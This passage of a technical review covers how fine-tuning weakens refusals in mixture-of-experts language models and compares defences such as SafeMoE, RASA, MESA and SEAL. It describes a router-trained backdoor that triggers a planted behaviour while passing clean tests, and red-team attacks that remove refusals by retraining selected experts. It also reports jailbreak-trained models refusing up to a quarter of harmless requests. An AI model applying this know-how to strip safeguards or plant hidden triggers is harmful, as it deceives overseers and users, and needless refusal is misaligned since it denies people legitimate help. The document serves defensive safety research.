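Training only the experts that a task uses most could plausibly help preserve refusal. If routing mostly follows topic, the experts that process database queries may rarely be the ones that support refusal, so the refusal experts would keep their weights. But the method has no rule to avoid refusal experts, and it could select an expert that serves both purposes. Someone who has a list of candidate refusal experts can compare it with the selected experts before training and exclude any that appear in both.

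Training only a few experts does not by itself preserve safety. In red-teaming work, Zhang and colleagues weakened refusals by tuning only a small set of experts chosen for their role in safety. Training experts in early layers also changes the hidden states that later routers receive, so harmful requests could stop reaching the refusal experts even if none of those experts are trained.

### Training only the router

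In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 48 router matrices together have about 12.6 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model. Training only these matrices leaves every expert and attention layer unchanged, so it can only change how the model combines its existing experts.

Training the router can change a model's behaviour even when the experts are frozen. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, describes such an experiment on OLMoE. Training the router on contaminated data made the model produce a chosen target behaviour when the input contained a particular trigger. Its accuracy on clean inputs held up, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the change.

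The effect depended mostly on one expert, which the model used unusually often on triggered inputs. Across eight repetitions, the trigger produced the target behaviour about 99.8% of the time. Switching off that expert lowered the rate to about 23%, while switching off comparable experts made little difference. The router already sent triggered inputs to that expert before the contaminated training, but this routing did not yet control the output.

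"Structural pseudo-alignment" refers to this combination of normal behaviour on most inputs and different behaviour on others. The experiment measured a planted behaviour rather than refusals and relied on contaminated data, so it doesn't show what happens when someone trains a router on harmless examples. It does show that a model's behaviour can change even when its experts stay the same, which is a good reason to freeze the router when the training data comes from someone else.

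### What fine-tuning tools do by default

Current tools mostly don't train the router unless the user asks them to. Unsloth, a library for fine-tuning on modest hardware, disables router training by default and advises against it without giving a reason. Qwen mentions the same default in its instructions for fine-tuning Qwen3's MoE models with Unsloth. Unsloth's own example for Qwen3-30B-A3B attaches LoRA matrices to attention and the experts.

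Hugging Face's PEFT library, a standard tool for LoRA, has more restrictive defaults. According to its documentation, it trains only the query and value matrices of attention, two of the matrices that determine how earlier text affects each token's representation. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes similar defaults for common model families. Kim and colleagues trained only these matrices in OLMoE. The defaults leave the router and experts frozen, but they don't protect the model against harmful data.

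The "all-linear" option needs care because it attaches LoRA to every linear layer, and whether that includes the router or the experts depends on how the software stores them. Version 4 of Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, stored each expert in Qwen3's MoE models as separate linear layers. Version 5 stores all the experts in a layer as a single block of parameters, which PEFT users may have to name explicitly, so the same setting could train the experts under version 4 and miss them under version 5. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components._peft.lora* has a comparable option, which is off by default. Oumi lets users list modules to exclude, and this list overrides "all-linear".

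The setting name `gate_proj` can also be misleading, because many papers call the router a gate, but `gate_proj` refers to one of the matrices inside an expert. According to VeOmni's *LoRA Fine-Tuning* guide, listing `gate_proj` for a typical MoE model attaches LoRA to the experts.

VeOmni also lets users train a single pair of LoRA matrices shared by all experts instead of the default separate matrices for each expert. Sharing saves memory but removes whatever protection the experts' separation provides. Every token that reaches any expert trains the shared pair, which then changes all the experts, including refusal experts that no training token reached.

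The safest check is to print the names of the trainable parameters before the run and compare the router's weights with the originals afterwards. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service may have to ask the provider for this information.

For ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, it makes sense to freeze the router, since training it has shown no clear benefit and adds another way for the model to lose refusals. Which of the other weights to train depends more on the task than on any known difference in safety.

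| Weights trained | Weights that stay the same | What can still weaken refusals | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | None | Changes anywhere in the model | 58% harmfulness score for OLMoE after harmful fine-tuning |
| Everything except the router | Router | Changed experts or attention, and rerouting through changed hidden states | Little difference from full training in MoE-Bench, which did not count refusals |
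| Selected experts | Attention, router, shared experts and all other experts | Changes in the trained experts, and rerouting in later layers | Less forgetting of general abilities, but no safety test |
| Attention only | Router and all experts | Changed attention, and rerouting through changed hidden states | 62% harmfulness score for OLMoE after harmful fine-tuning |
| Router only | Attention and all experts | Rerouting | Planted behaviour on triggered inputs, with refusals not measured |

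## Penalising routing drift during fine-tuning

Freezing the router leaves its input free to change, so harmful requests can still end up at different experts. SafeMoE (Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026) records how the aligned model routes a set of harmful requests, then penalises departures from that routing at intervals during fine-tuning. This cut OLMoE's harmfulness score after harmful fine-tuning from 62% to 5% and added about 2% to the training time. The penalty also changes other parts of the model, and those changes could be what restores the refusals, so Kim and colleagues' view that routing is central to safety in MoE models doesn't follow from this result.

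### The loss and the algorithm

The penalty is safety routing drift with one extra setting, a temperature $\tau$ that divides the router's logits before the softmax. Let $r$ be the aligned model's logits at the last token of a harmful instruction, and $r'$ the logits of the model in training. Then, for each MoE layer,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{r'_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r'_j/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

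With $\tau = 1$, this is exactly the drift defined earlier. Training alternates between the user's data and the penalty:

1. Run the aligned model once on a set of harmful instructions, 100 by default, and store its routing at the last token of each.
2. Fine-tune on the user's data in the ordinary way.
3. After a fixed number of steps, go through all the harmful instructions in batches. For each batch, compute the penalty and take an optimiser step that lowers it.
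4. Return to the user's data, and repeat until training ends.

The instructions need no answers, so the trainer doesn't have to collect harmful responses. The stored routing also takes very little space. For OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts, the routing for 100 instructions is 102,400 numbers. Once those numbers are on disk, the trainer no longer needs a second copy of the aligned model in memory.

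SafeMoE minimises the task loss and the penalty in separate steps. A more common design would add a weighted penalty to the task loss and minimise the sum at every step, which would require tuning the weight. Most of SafeMoE's training steps also need no more compute than usual, because they don't use the harmful instructions.

The gradient of the penalty with respect to each logit has a simple form:

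$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{reg}}}{\partial r'_i} = \frac{q_i - p_i}{\tau}$$

The penalty is zero before fine-tuning, when the two models are identical, and grows as their routing diverges. In the four-expert layer, suppose fine-tuning has lowered expert 2's logit by 0.4, so that expert 3 runs in its place. At $\tau = 1$, expert 2's probability has dropped from 0.275 to 0.203, and the penalty's gradient with respect to its logit is about −0.07. A gradient descent step raises the logit and, if the step is large enough, brings expert 2 back into the selection.

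### Choosing the settings

The temperature determines which experts' drift is penalised most. The table gives the penalty for three changes to the four-expert layer, whose logits start at 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.1.

| Change | Experts that run afterwards | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's logit falls by 0.4 | 1 and 2 | 0.019 | 0.078 | 0.29 |
| Expert 2's logit falls by 0.4 | 1 and 3 | 0.015 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
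| Expert 4's logit rises by 0.4 | 1 and 2 | 0.006 | 0.006 | almost 0 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 has the intended effect: it more than triples the penalty for losing expert 2 and leaves the penalty for the irrelevant change in expert 4 where it was. At 0.1, however, expert 1 has nearly all the probability. The penalty for losing expert 2 is smaller than it was at 0.5, and the penalty for a harmless dip in expert 1 is 14 times as large. Real layers with 64 experts usually have flatter probabilities than this toy layer, so the same temperature is less extreme there.

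Kim and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 1.3 on OLMoE. Low temperatures greatly reduced harmfulness, and task accuracy hardly changed across the range. The size of the penalty probably matters less than which experts it emphasises. Their optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so tripling the penalty doesn't triple the step.

The interval between penalty rounds is harder to judge, because the published sensitivity tests don't vary it. In the OLMoE run, the first round seems to have come after about 150 of roughly 500 steps, which allows about three rounds in total. Drift clearly fell at that point, and later checkpoints had far lower harmfulness scores than with ordinary fine-tuning. Nothing holds the routing in place between rounds, so it would be sensible to run one just before saving the final model, whatever the interval.

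Using a larger number of harmful instructions made the model safer and took proportionally more time. With 100 instructions, the penalty added 17 seconds to a run of 809 seconds, and with 200 it added about 39. The added time is small because a few passes over 100 short instructions require little computation compared with three passes over 5,500 training examples.

The trainer can also apply the penalty to only some layers. In OLMoE, penalising the top four layers alone worked much better than penalising any lower group of four, and penalising the top eight worked about as well as penalising all 16. Penalising fewer layers is reasonable in a very deep model, but it reduces overhead very little when the total is only 2%.

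### Results on eight models

Kim and colleagues tested SafeMoE on the same harmful fine-tuning runs as before. They fine-tuned the three smaller models on SAMSum mixed with harmful examples, and the five larger ones on harmful examples alone. They also used a second ordinary task, SQL, where the model writes database queries from plain-English questions, again with harmful examples mixed in.

All of these runs used LoRA with a rank of 8, a batch size of 32 and three passes over the data. A separate run fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights to test whether the method depends on LoRA. The table gives harmfulness scores on JailbreakBench.

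| Model | Fine-tuning data | Weights trained | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | SAMSum and harmful | Attention (LoRA) | 62 | 5 |
| OLMoE | SQL and harmful | Attention (LoRA) | 64 | 17 |
| OLMoE | SAMSum and harmful | All | 58 | 2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | SAMSum and harmful | Attention (LoRA) | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | SAMSum and harmful | Attention (LoRA) | 70 | 1 |
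| GPT-OSS-20B | Harmful only | Attention (LoRA) | 84 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Harmful only | Attention (LoRA) | 79 | 3 |

The effects are large and hold in models with very different routers. Llama 4 Scout sends each token to one of 16 routed experts per layer, and OLMoE sends each to eight of 64. JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, so small differences between the scores in the last column mean little. A model that gives no harmful answers to the 100 requests could still have a true harmful-answer rate of up to about 3%. The drops from ordinary fine-tuning are far too large to be due to chance.

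SafeMoE works less well when OLMoE is fine-tuned on SQL. The model then answers 17 of 100 harmful requests, whereas the aligned version answered none. That is a good deal of safety to lose, and a company would be wrong to ship the model because of the 5% figure for SAMSum. The cause is unclear, but the problem isn't unique to SafeMoE, since the rival defences that Kim and colleagues tuned on both tasks also did worse on SQL.

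The model still learned its task with the penalty, as accuracy stayed within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning and the loss on the user's data followed nearly the same curve. When Kim and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights, its summarising score was 51.0 with the penalty and 50.4 without, up from 31.8 in the aligned model. Fine-tuning on purely harmful data also damaged the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, Phi-3.5-MoE and Mixtral 8x22B, and SafeMoE reduced that damage. Kim and colleagues think the penalty kept these models from overfitting to the harmful examples.

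As the share of harmful examples in OLMoE's SAMSum data increased from 0% to 30%, the harmfulness score rose steeply under ordinary fine-tuning but stayed low with SafeMoE. SafeMoE also reduced harmfulness in all ten of the benchmark's categories, including fraud and privacy, where models fine-tuned without it had been most likely to help.

### Four defences designed for dense models

Kim and colleagues compared SafeMoE with four existing defences, none of which takes routing into account. Two of them act during fine-tuning:

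- SafeInstr adds examples of safe responses to the training data, so that the model keeps practising refusal while it learns the task.
- SaLoRA chooses the starting values of the LoRA matrices so that training disturbs the model's safety-related features less.

The other two repair the model afterwards, without more training:

- Antidote looks for the weights that contribute most to harmful output and removes a small share of them.
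- SafeDelta examines the difference between the fine-tuned and the aligned weights and adjusts it, trying to keep what the task needs and limit the loss of safety.

The next table gives harmfulness scores on a second benchmark, HEx-PHI, developed from the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote for their 2023 experiments. All three models were trained on SAMSum and harmful examples. The last column shows how much time each defence added to OLMoE's training.

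| | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.3 | 8.7 | 5.7 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.7 | 33.0 | 83.0 | |
| SafeInstr | 52.0 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 2.0% |
| SaLoRA | 39.3 | 34.7 | 64.7 | 92.4% |
| Antidote | 53.3 | 24.7 | 68.0 | 0.7% |
| SafeDelta | 21.7 | 28.7 | 41.0 | 6.5% |
| SafeMoE | 6.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.1% |

SafeMoE did best on all three models and brought two of them to roughly their original level or below. OLMoE ended at 6.3%, well above its original 0.3%. SafeInstr came close on Qwen1.5-MoE but left OLMoE answering half of the requests. SaLoRA nearly doubled the training time and gave Qwen1.5-MoE no protection.

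Some of the gap between SafeMoE and its rivals depends on how much task accuracy one is willing to give up. For each rival, Kim and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest harmfulness score among those that reduced accuracy by no more than 1%. Harsher settings made the models safer. On JailbreakBench, they brought OLMoE's score after training on SAMSum as low as 12 with SafeDelta, 17 with SaLoRA and 18 with Antidote, but reduced the summarising score by 1.2 to 1.8 points. These are respectable results for methods that don't account for the experts, although SafeMoE reached 5 with a smaller loss.

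On SQL, the best scores were 25 for SaLoRA, 33 for SafeDelta and 36 for Antidote, compared with 17 for SafeMoE. SaLoRA lost almost five points of task accuracy in reaching 25.

The tuning results cover SaLoRA, Antidote and SafeDelta but not SafeInstr. That is a pity, because SafeInstr is the simplest of the four and has an obvious setting to adjust, the number of safe examples. It takes about as much time as SafeMoE and needs no access to the router. A trainer who can't modify the training loop might still get a fair amount of protection by adding more refusals to the data, but this comparison doesn't show how much.

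### Why the success doesn't single out routing

Kim and colleagues base their main argument for the importance of routing on full fine-tuning, where harmful data can change every expert in OLMoE, including any that support refusal. A penalty on routing alone still reduced the harmfulness score from 58% to 2%. They argue that sending harmful requests back to the experts wouldn't have helped if those experts had lost their ability to refuse.

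The argument would work if the penalty changed nothing except the routing. But the penalty is a loss computed from the routing, and its gradient reaches every trainable weight that comes before a router. For a hidden state $h'$ entering a router with matrix $W_r$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{reg}}}{\partial h'} = \frac{1}{\tau} W_r^{\top}(q - p)$$

The penalty's gradient flows back from the router into the attention of the same layer and into the attention and experts of all earlier layers. A penalty step in full fine-tuning can therefore restore the old routing by changing the router, or by undoing part of what the harmful data did to attention and the experts. Only the second would also repair damage unrelated to routing, and the harmfulness score does not distinguish between the two.

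In the LoRA runs, Kim and colleagues trained only attention weights in all eight models, so the router itself did not change. The penalty could reduce drift only by changing attention so that the hidden states became more like the aligned model's in the ways that affect routing. A hidden state that resembles the aligned model's might produce a refusal whichever experts process it.

The penalty directly constrains only a small part of the hidden state. OLMoE's hidden states have 2,048 components, which the router maps to 64 logits. Adding the same amount to all 64 logits doesn't change the softmax, so in each layer the penalty constrains at most 63 directions out of 2,048. But because so few weights are trainable, a change that pulls the hidden state back in those 63 directions in every layer at once will probably pull it back in many others too.

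A control experiment would help show whether the penalty protects refusals by preserving routing or by preserving hidden states in general. It would replace the router's matrix in the penalty with a random matrix of the same shape, leave the real router alone, and use the random matrix's outputs on the aligned model's hidden states as the target. The penalty would then hold the hidden states in 63 arbitrary directions that have no special connection to routing. If that protected refusals about as well, the benefit would come from preserving hidden states in general. The same method would work in a dense model, which has no routing to protect. Nobody seems to have tried it.

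Another informative experiment would fine-tune all the weights but let the penalty steps update only the router matrices. Attention and the experts would keep whatever they had learned from the harmful data. A score near 2% would be good evidence for Kim and colleagues' reading, and a score near 58% would be strong evidence against it.

Some of their other results fit either explanation, including the success of penalising the upper layers, where OLMoE's drift was largest. A penalty on the top four layers sends gradients to the attention in all 16 layers, because they all contribute to the hidden states that the top routers receive, whereas a penalty on the bottom four can't reach the attention in the 12 layers above. The upper layers would therefore be the better place for the penalty even if routing made no difference to refusal.

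Kim and colleagues also found that SafeMoE made the models use their "safety-critical" experts slightly more than the aligned versions did. But they identified these experts by ranking all experts by activation on harmful instructions, and didn't ablate any or control for topic. An expert that processes text about weapons could therefore rank highly without contributing to refusal. The increase is also odd because the penalty is lowest when the routing exactly matches that of the aligned model.

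The rival defences provide some evidence against routing as the main cause. According to Kim and colleagues, all four left substantial drift in OLMoE's upper layers. SafeDelta still cut the harmfulness score from 62% to between 12% and 18%, depending on its setting. If most refusals can return while the drift remains, the drift can't have caused most of the loss of refusals, at least in that model. However, drift is averaged over all the experts, so the part that matters for refusal may have shrunk while the average stayed high.

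Zhang and colleagues also tested the penalty against fine-tuning that retrains the experts directly. In this test, SafeMoE lowered the average rate of usable harmful answers across three models only from 61.2% to 46.2%. They conclude that preserving the routing is not enough if the experts themselves have changed, and they attribute the 15-point reduction to the penalty making the experts harder to retrain.

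This seems to clash with the 2% harmfulness score that SafeMoE achieved when all of OLMoE's weights were trainable. The difference may come from how much each kind of training changed the experts. Most of Kim and colleagues' data was dialogue summaries, and training the experts as well as attention did no more damage than training attention alone, so the harmful examples may have changed the experts very little. Zhang and colleagues targeted the experts, leaving them as the only place where the model could learn to comply, so a penalty on routing would have much less to correct.

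The best evidence that changes in routing cause part of the safety loss is still the experiment in which Kim and colleagues restored a fine-tuned model's original routing without changing its weights. SafeMoE's success alone adds little to that evidence. It shows that keeping a model's routing close to that of the aligned model is an effective way to preserve refusals, which is useful even if routing changes turn out not to explain the loss.

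### Limits in practice

The method works only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it. A company that sells fine-tuning can add the penalty to every customer's run without seeing or judging the customer's data, which is the use Kim and colleagues have in mind. A firm that adapts an open model can add it to its own runs. SafeMoE offers no protection to a developer who releases weights to the public, because anyone who wants a model that complies with harmful requests can leave the penalty out.

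The trainer also has to supply the harmful instructions, and the penalty measures drift only on those. It protects against harmful requests on other subjects only if they follow similar routes, which is less certain because routing mostly follows topic. A list of requests about weapons and malware might do little to protect against medical misinformation or stalking. A good list would cover the kinds of harm that matter for the product, include requests in the languages the product will serve, and contain nothing from the test set.

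SafeMoE constrains routing only at the last token of each instruction. If only one position can be constrained, this is a sensible choice, because the model is about to begin its answer. But routing can still change at the earlier tokens and at every token of the reply. A model could begin with a refusal and then comply, or behave well on a single question and badly later in a long conversation. JailbreakBench and HEx-PHI consist of single requests, so they would not reveal failures that appear only later in a conversation.

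A fine-tuned model can select different experts even when routing drift is low, and Kim and colleagues don't report how often the selected experts changed in their protected models. Anyone who uses the penalty should therefore also log top-$k$ overlap on harmful instructions that the penalty doesn't use.

An attacker who supplies the training data might also adapt to the defence. Kim and colleagues tested larger doses of harmful data, but they don't appear to have tested data designed to evade SafeMoE by weakening refusals without changing the measured routing. Zhang and colleagues showed that a model can lose many of its refusals despite the penalty, although in their setting the attacker controlled the training as well as the data. It is an open question whether an attacker could achieve as much through data alone, and a provider that accepts uploads from strangers shouldn't assume that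 they can't.

*RASA* (Liang et al., 2026) includes SafeMoE in its jailbreak comparison, but Kim and colleagues didn't design SafeMoE to resist jailbreaks. Its penalty can only hold a model to the routing it had before fine-tuning. If the aligned model already answers a disguised request, keeping its routing keeps that weakness too. There is also less worth preserving in a model that had poor safety training to begin with, such as Mixtral 8x7B.

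The evidence for the penalty is weaker for people who fine-tune on harmless data, because the headline results all come from runs with harmful examples. Harmless data produced less drift and less harm in the same models, so the penalty has less drift to correct and presumably works at least as well. No group other than Kim and colleagues seems to have checked this on an ordinary task. The penalty is still probably worth using for anyone who controls the training loop and can assemble a hundred harmful requests, since it adds only about 2% to the time and barely reduces accuracy.

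## Training safety into the experts before others fine-tune the model

A developer who releases a model's weights can't make anyone freeze the router or add a routing penalty, so any protection must already be in the weights. Four recent methods change an MoE model's experts before release. RASA retrains the experts that jailbreaks use, MESA spreads refusal over more experts, SEAL strengthens the shared experts, and REX moves hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer then deletes. RASA and MESA target jailbreaks, and neither paper reports a test under later fine-tuning. SEAL made a harmful fine-tuning attack less effective, but the protected models still complied with 34% to 88% of harmful requests afterwards. REX kept part of its effect after ordinary fine-tuning.

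### Retraining the experts that jailbreaks use

Liang and colleagues designed RASA to make a model refuse jailbreaks without relying on the rerouting that ordinary safety training causes. It uses pairs of prompts with the same harmful purpose, one a plain request that the model refuses and the other a jailbreak that it answers. RASA rechecks the model's responses in every training round and drops any pair that no longer fits this pattern.

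Each expert $e$ in layer $l$ gets a score for how much more often the model uses it on the jailbreaks:

$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active}_{l,e} \mid \text{jailbreaks}) - P(\text{active}_{l,e} \mid \text{plain requests})$$

An expert that is active on 30% of the jailbreak inputs and 12% of the plain ones scores 0.18. The highest scorers are the jailbreak-activated experts. Training then alternates between experts and router:

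1. Select the experts with the highest scores, about 10–15% of those in each layer.
2. Freeze the router and all other experts, and train the selected ones to refuse the jailbreaks. For a jailbreak prompt $x$ and a refusal $y$, the loss is $L_{\text{expert}} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$. Another language model writes the refusals in varied wording, so that the experts don't just memorise one phrase.
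3. Freeze all the experts and train the router to treat jailbreaks like plain requests.
4. Repeat with a new selection, for three rounds in total.

The router's loss in step 3 is

$$L_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{plain}} \,\|\, \bar p^{(l)}_{\text{jailbreak}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\bar p$ is the router's probabilities averaged over a batch of prompts. SafeMoE's penalty compares two versions of a model on the same request, whereas this loss compares two kinds of prompt in one model. It also matches only the averages, so individual jailbreaks can still take unusual routes.

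Liang and colleagues used RASA to train OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B on three kinds of jailbreak together, then tested them on 100 harmful purposes held out of training. Before training, OLMoE responded harmlessly to 10–47% of the prompts, depending on the jailbreak, and Qwen3 to 4–9%. Afterward, both models responded harmlessly to at least 98% of the prompts for each jailbreak. Training on only one kind of jailbreak often gave little protection against the others. A Qwen3 model trained only on persuasive prompts still failed on every FlipAttack prompt.

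The training also makes the models refuse more harmless requests. Liang and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as asking how to kill a computer process. Training on all three jailbreaks raised the refusal rate from 5% to 24% for Qwen3 and from 17% to 24% for OLMoE. Refusing a quarter of such requests will annoy users, but full fine-tuning was far worse, making Qwen3 refuse 50% to 97% of them.

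RASA is also less effective in conversations. On multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, OLMoE gave harmless responses 68% of the time and Qwen3 76% after RASA training on such conversations. Against AI agents that adapt their approach between turns, the best version of OLMoE gave harmless responses only 45–55% of the time.

### What the expert swaps show

Liang and colleagues tested whether the selected experts were responsible for the improvement by swapping weights between the original OLMoE and the RASA version.

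In the necessity test, restoring the selected experts' original weights in the RASA model lowered its harmlessness from 1.00 to 0.31. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 0.92. In the sufficiency test, copying only the retrained experts into the original model raised its harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74.

These large effects show that most of what RASA taught the model is in the retrained experts, not the router. The random comparison is weaker than it looks because, over a whole run on one kind of jailbreak, RASA trained 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts. A random set therefore consists mostly of experts that never changed, and restoring those unchanged experts has no effect. The sufficiency test has no random comparison.

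The swaps also do not show that these experts caused the original weakness. When Liang and colleagues trained randomly chosen experts instead, the model resisted the jailbreak it was trained on about equally well, but its refusal rate on harmless requests was 22 to 72 percentage points higher than with RASA. They take this as a sign that training random experts makes a model safer by disrupting its routing. It could also mean that almost any sizeable set of experts can learn to refuse, and that choosing the ones activated by jailbreaks mainly limits the side effects.

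Training only the router lowered OLMoE's harmlessness on FlipAttack from 0.47 to 0.18. Giving jailbreaks roughly the same average routing as refused requests is evidently not enough to make the model refuse them.

### Why safety gained by rerouting may not last

Suppose a jailbreak token reaches the four-expert layer with router logits of 2.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1. Experts 1 and 3 run, and expert 3 helps the model comply. Ordinary safety training might fix this by raising expert 2's logit from 1.2 to 1.6, so that experts 1 and 2 run and the model refuses.

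A customer then fine-tunes the model on harmless data, which lowers expert 2's logit for this token to 1.4. Expert 3 runs again, and it is as compliant as before because the safety training didn't have to change it. If the developer had trained expert 3 to refuse, the drop wouldn't matter much, since both routes would support a refusal.

This worry is reasonable. The routing-restoration test removed more than half of the safety that OLMoE had gained from full fine-tuning, but hardly any of what it had gained from RASA. Even harmless fine-tuning causes some routing drift, and that drift alone might undo safety that came from rerouting.

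But later drift need not recreate the old routing. It could send the jailbreak token to expert 4, which neither kind of safety training updated. Fine-tuning can also change the retrained experts directly, or change attention so that they receive different inputs. RASA protects against one way of losing safety, and it's unclear how often fine-tuned models lose it that way.

Jailbreak tokens might keep reaching the retrained experts after fine-tuning because of where those experts are located. In OLMoE, 86–96% of them were in the first four of 16 layers, while the drift that Kim and colleagues measured was concentrated in the later layers. But the experts' output still has to pass through a dozen more layers, whose attention and routing may have changed.

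Liang and colleagues do not report testing whether a RASA model stays safe after later fine-tuning. To test this, researchers could start with two equally safe copies of OLMoE, one trained with RASA and the other with full fine-tuning. They could then train both on the same harmless data and run the jailbreaks again. If the rerouting argument is right, the RASA copy should lose less safety.

### Spreading safety over more experts

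*SAFEx* found that disabling a handful of experts can remove a good share of a model's refusals. *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) therefore proposes teaching refusal to a larger set of experts, so that no small group is indispensable.

The difficulty is choosing experts that can learn this without forgetting other things. MESA runs the model on 1,000 examples, half about safety and half general, and ranks the experts by how often the model uses them. Each expert then has a cost that depends on its percentile rank $f$, where 0 is the most used and 100 the least:

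$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f + \alpha)(100 - f)^2}$$

The penalty is lowest at $f = (100 - 2\alpha)/3$. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Sun and colleagues set $\alpha = 20$, which puts the minimum at the 20th percentile. Compared with that minimum, the penalty is about 23 times as large for a rarely used expert at the 90th percentile but only 1.3 times as large for the most-used expert, so the formula mainly discourages training rarely used experts.

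Sun and colleagues argue that small changes to rarely used experts do a lot of damage. Their theorem assumes this, because one of its premises is that an expert's sensitivity grows faster than its use declines. Their experiment is better evidence. They trained different groups of experts and found that changing those rarely used on general text hurt other abilities.

MESA chooses experts using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total transport cost, with a penalty for departing from the model's existing pattern of expert use. It then trains the top 15% of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, or 10% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, together with the router.

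The same idea sets the router's target for each token. If $p_i$ is the original model's probability for expert $i$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty, then the target is

$$\pi_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-C_i/\varepsilon}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-C_j/\varepsilon}}$$

On safety data, this makes high-cost experts less probable and low-cost experts more probable. On general data, MESA sets every cost to zero, so the target is the original routing. This is roughly the reverse of SafeMoE, which constrains only the routing of harmful requests.

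MESA raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rate of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a large set of jailbreak prompts, from 43.4% to 90.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 77.7% but cut the model's score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, from 56.0% to 16.2%. MESA raised the GSM8K score to 66.1%. With MESA, Qwen3 reached 97.7% on WildJailbreak but lost 6.2 points on a coding test and 4.6 on graduate-level science questions. None of the benchmarks measures refusals of harmless requests, so MESA can't be compared with RASA on that point.

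When Sun and colleagues disabled the models' most active safety experts, MESA models also stayed safer than models repaired with SAFEx in most tests. A separate attack that manipulates routing never succeeded against either the MESA version or the ordinarily fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so resisting that attack doesn't seem to require spreading safety across experts.

Sun and colleagues do not report any tests under later fine-tuning. Spreading refusal over many experts could help if the later training changes only a few of them, as expert-specialised fine-tuning does. It offers less protection against training that updates every weight or changes attention.

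MESA also depends partly on the router. Training only the selected experts brought DeepSeek-V2-Lite to 76.2% on WildJailbreak, and training the router as well added the remaining 15 points. Routing drift would put those 15 points at risk.

### Strengthening the shared experts

Many MoE models have shared experts, which the router can't bypass. SEAL, a method by Meng and colleagues, attaches LoRA matrices to these experts, trains the matrices to make safe responses more likely, and freezes the rest of the model. At a rank of 64, this trains between 0.06% and 0.25% of the parameters, depending on the model. The developer can merge the matrices into the model's weights before release, so the model runs as fast as before.

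The training data consists of 41,251 prompts, each with a safer and a less safe response that human annotators had compared. SEAL learns from them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with safe response $y_s$ and unsafe response $y_u$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_s \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_u \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

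Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with the LoRA matrices, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the expression in brackets is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the safe response relative to that of the unsafe one.

SEAL++ adds a penalty that should stop this training from damaging the safety features that the shared experts already have. Meng and colleagues first record which neurons in each shared expert respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts, typically 1–3% of them. A diagonal matrix $C$ has a 0 for each of these neurons and a 1 for every other. The full loss is then

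$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left\| B_m A_m (I - C_m) \right\|_F^2$$

where $M$ is the number of shared-expert modules, $BA$ is the LoRA update, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Multiplying by $I - C$ keeps only the columns of the update that belong to the marked neurons, and the squared norm adds up the squares of their entries. The penalty is zero when the update avoids those columns altogether, and this is why Meng and colleagues call it an orthogonal constraint. Anyone who wants to reimplement it should note that an expert has three weight matrices, and the columns correspond to its neurons only in the last one. In the other two, the neurons are rows.

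### SEAL after harmful fine-tuning

Meng and colleagues simulated an attacker by fine-tuning each model for three epochs on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The attack could change every weight, including those of the shared experts. GPT-5-nano then judged how often the models complied.

| Model | Original, before the attack (%) | Original, after (%) | SEAL, after (%) | SEAL++, after (%) |
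|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 | 86.9 | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 | 77.8 | 48.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 | 53.2 | 47.1 | 33.8 |

Both versions lowered the attack's success rate on all four models. Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded 78% of the time without protection, 64% with SEAL and 63% with SEAL++. The loss of safety was still very large. Even the lowest rate with protection, 33.8% for Qwen3.5 with SEAL++, is almost six times the unprotected model's rate before the attack.

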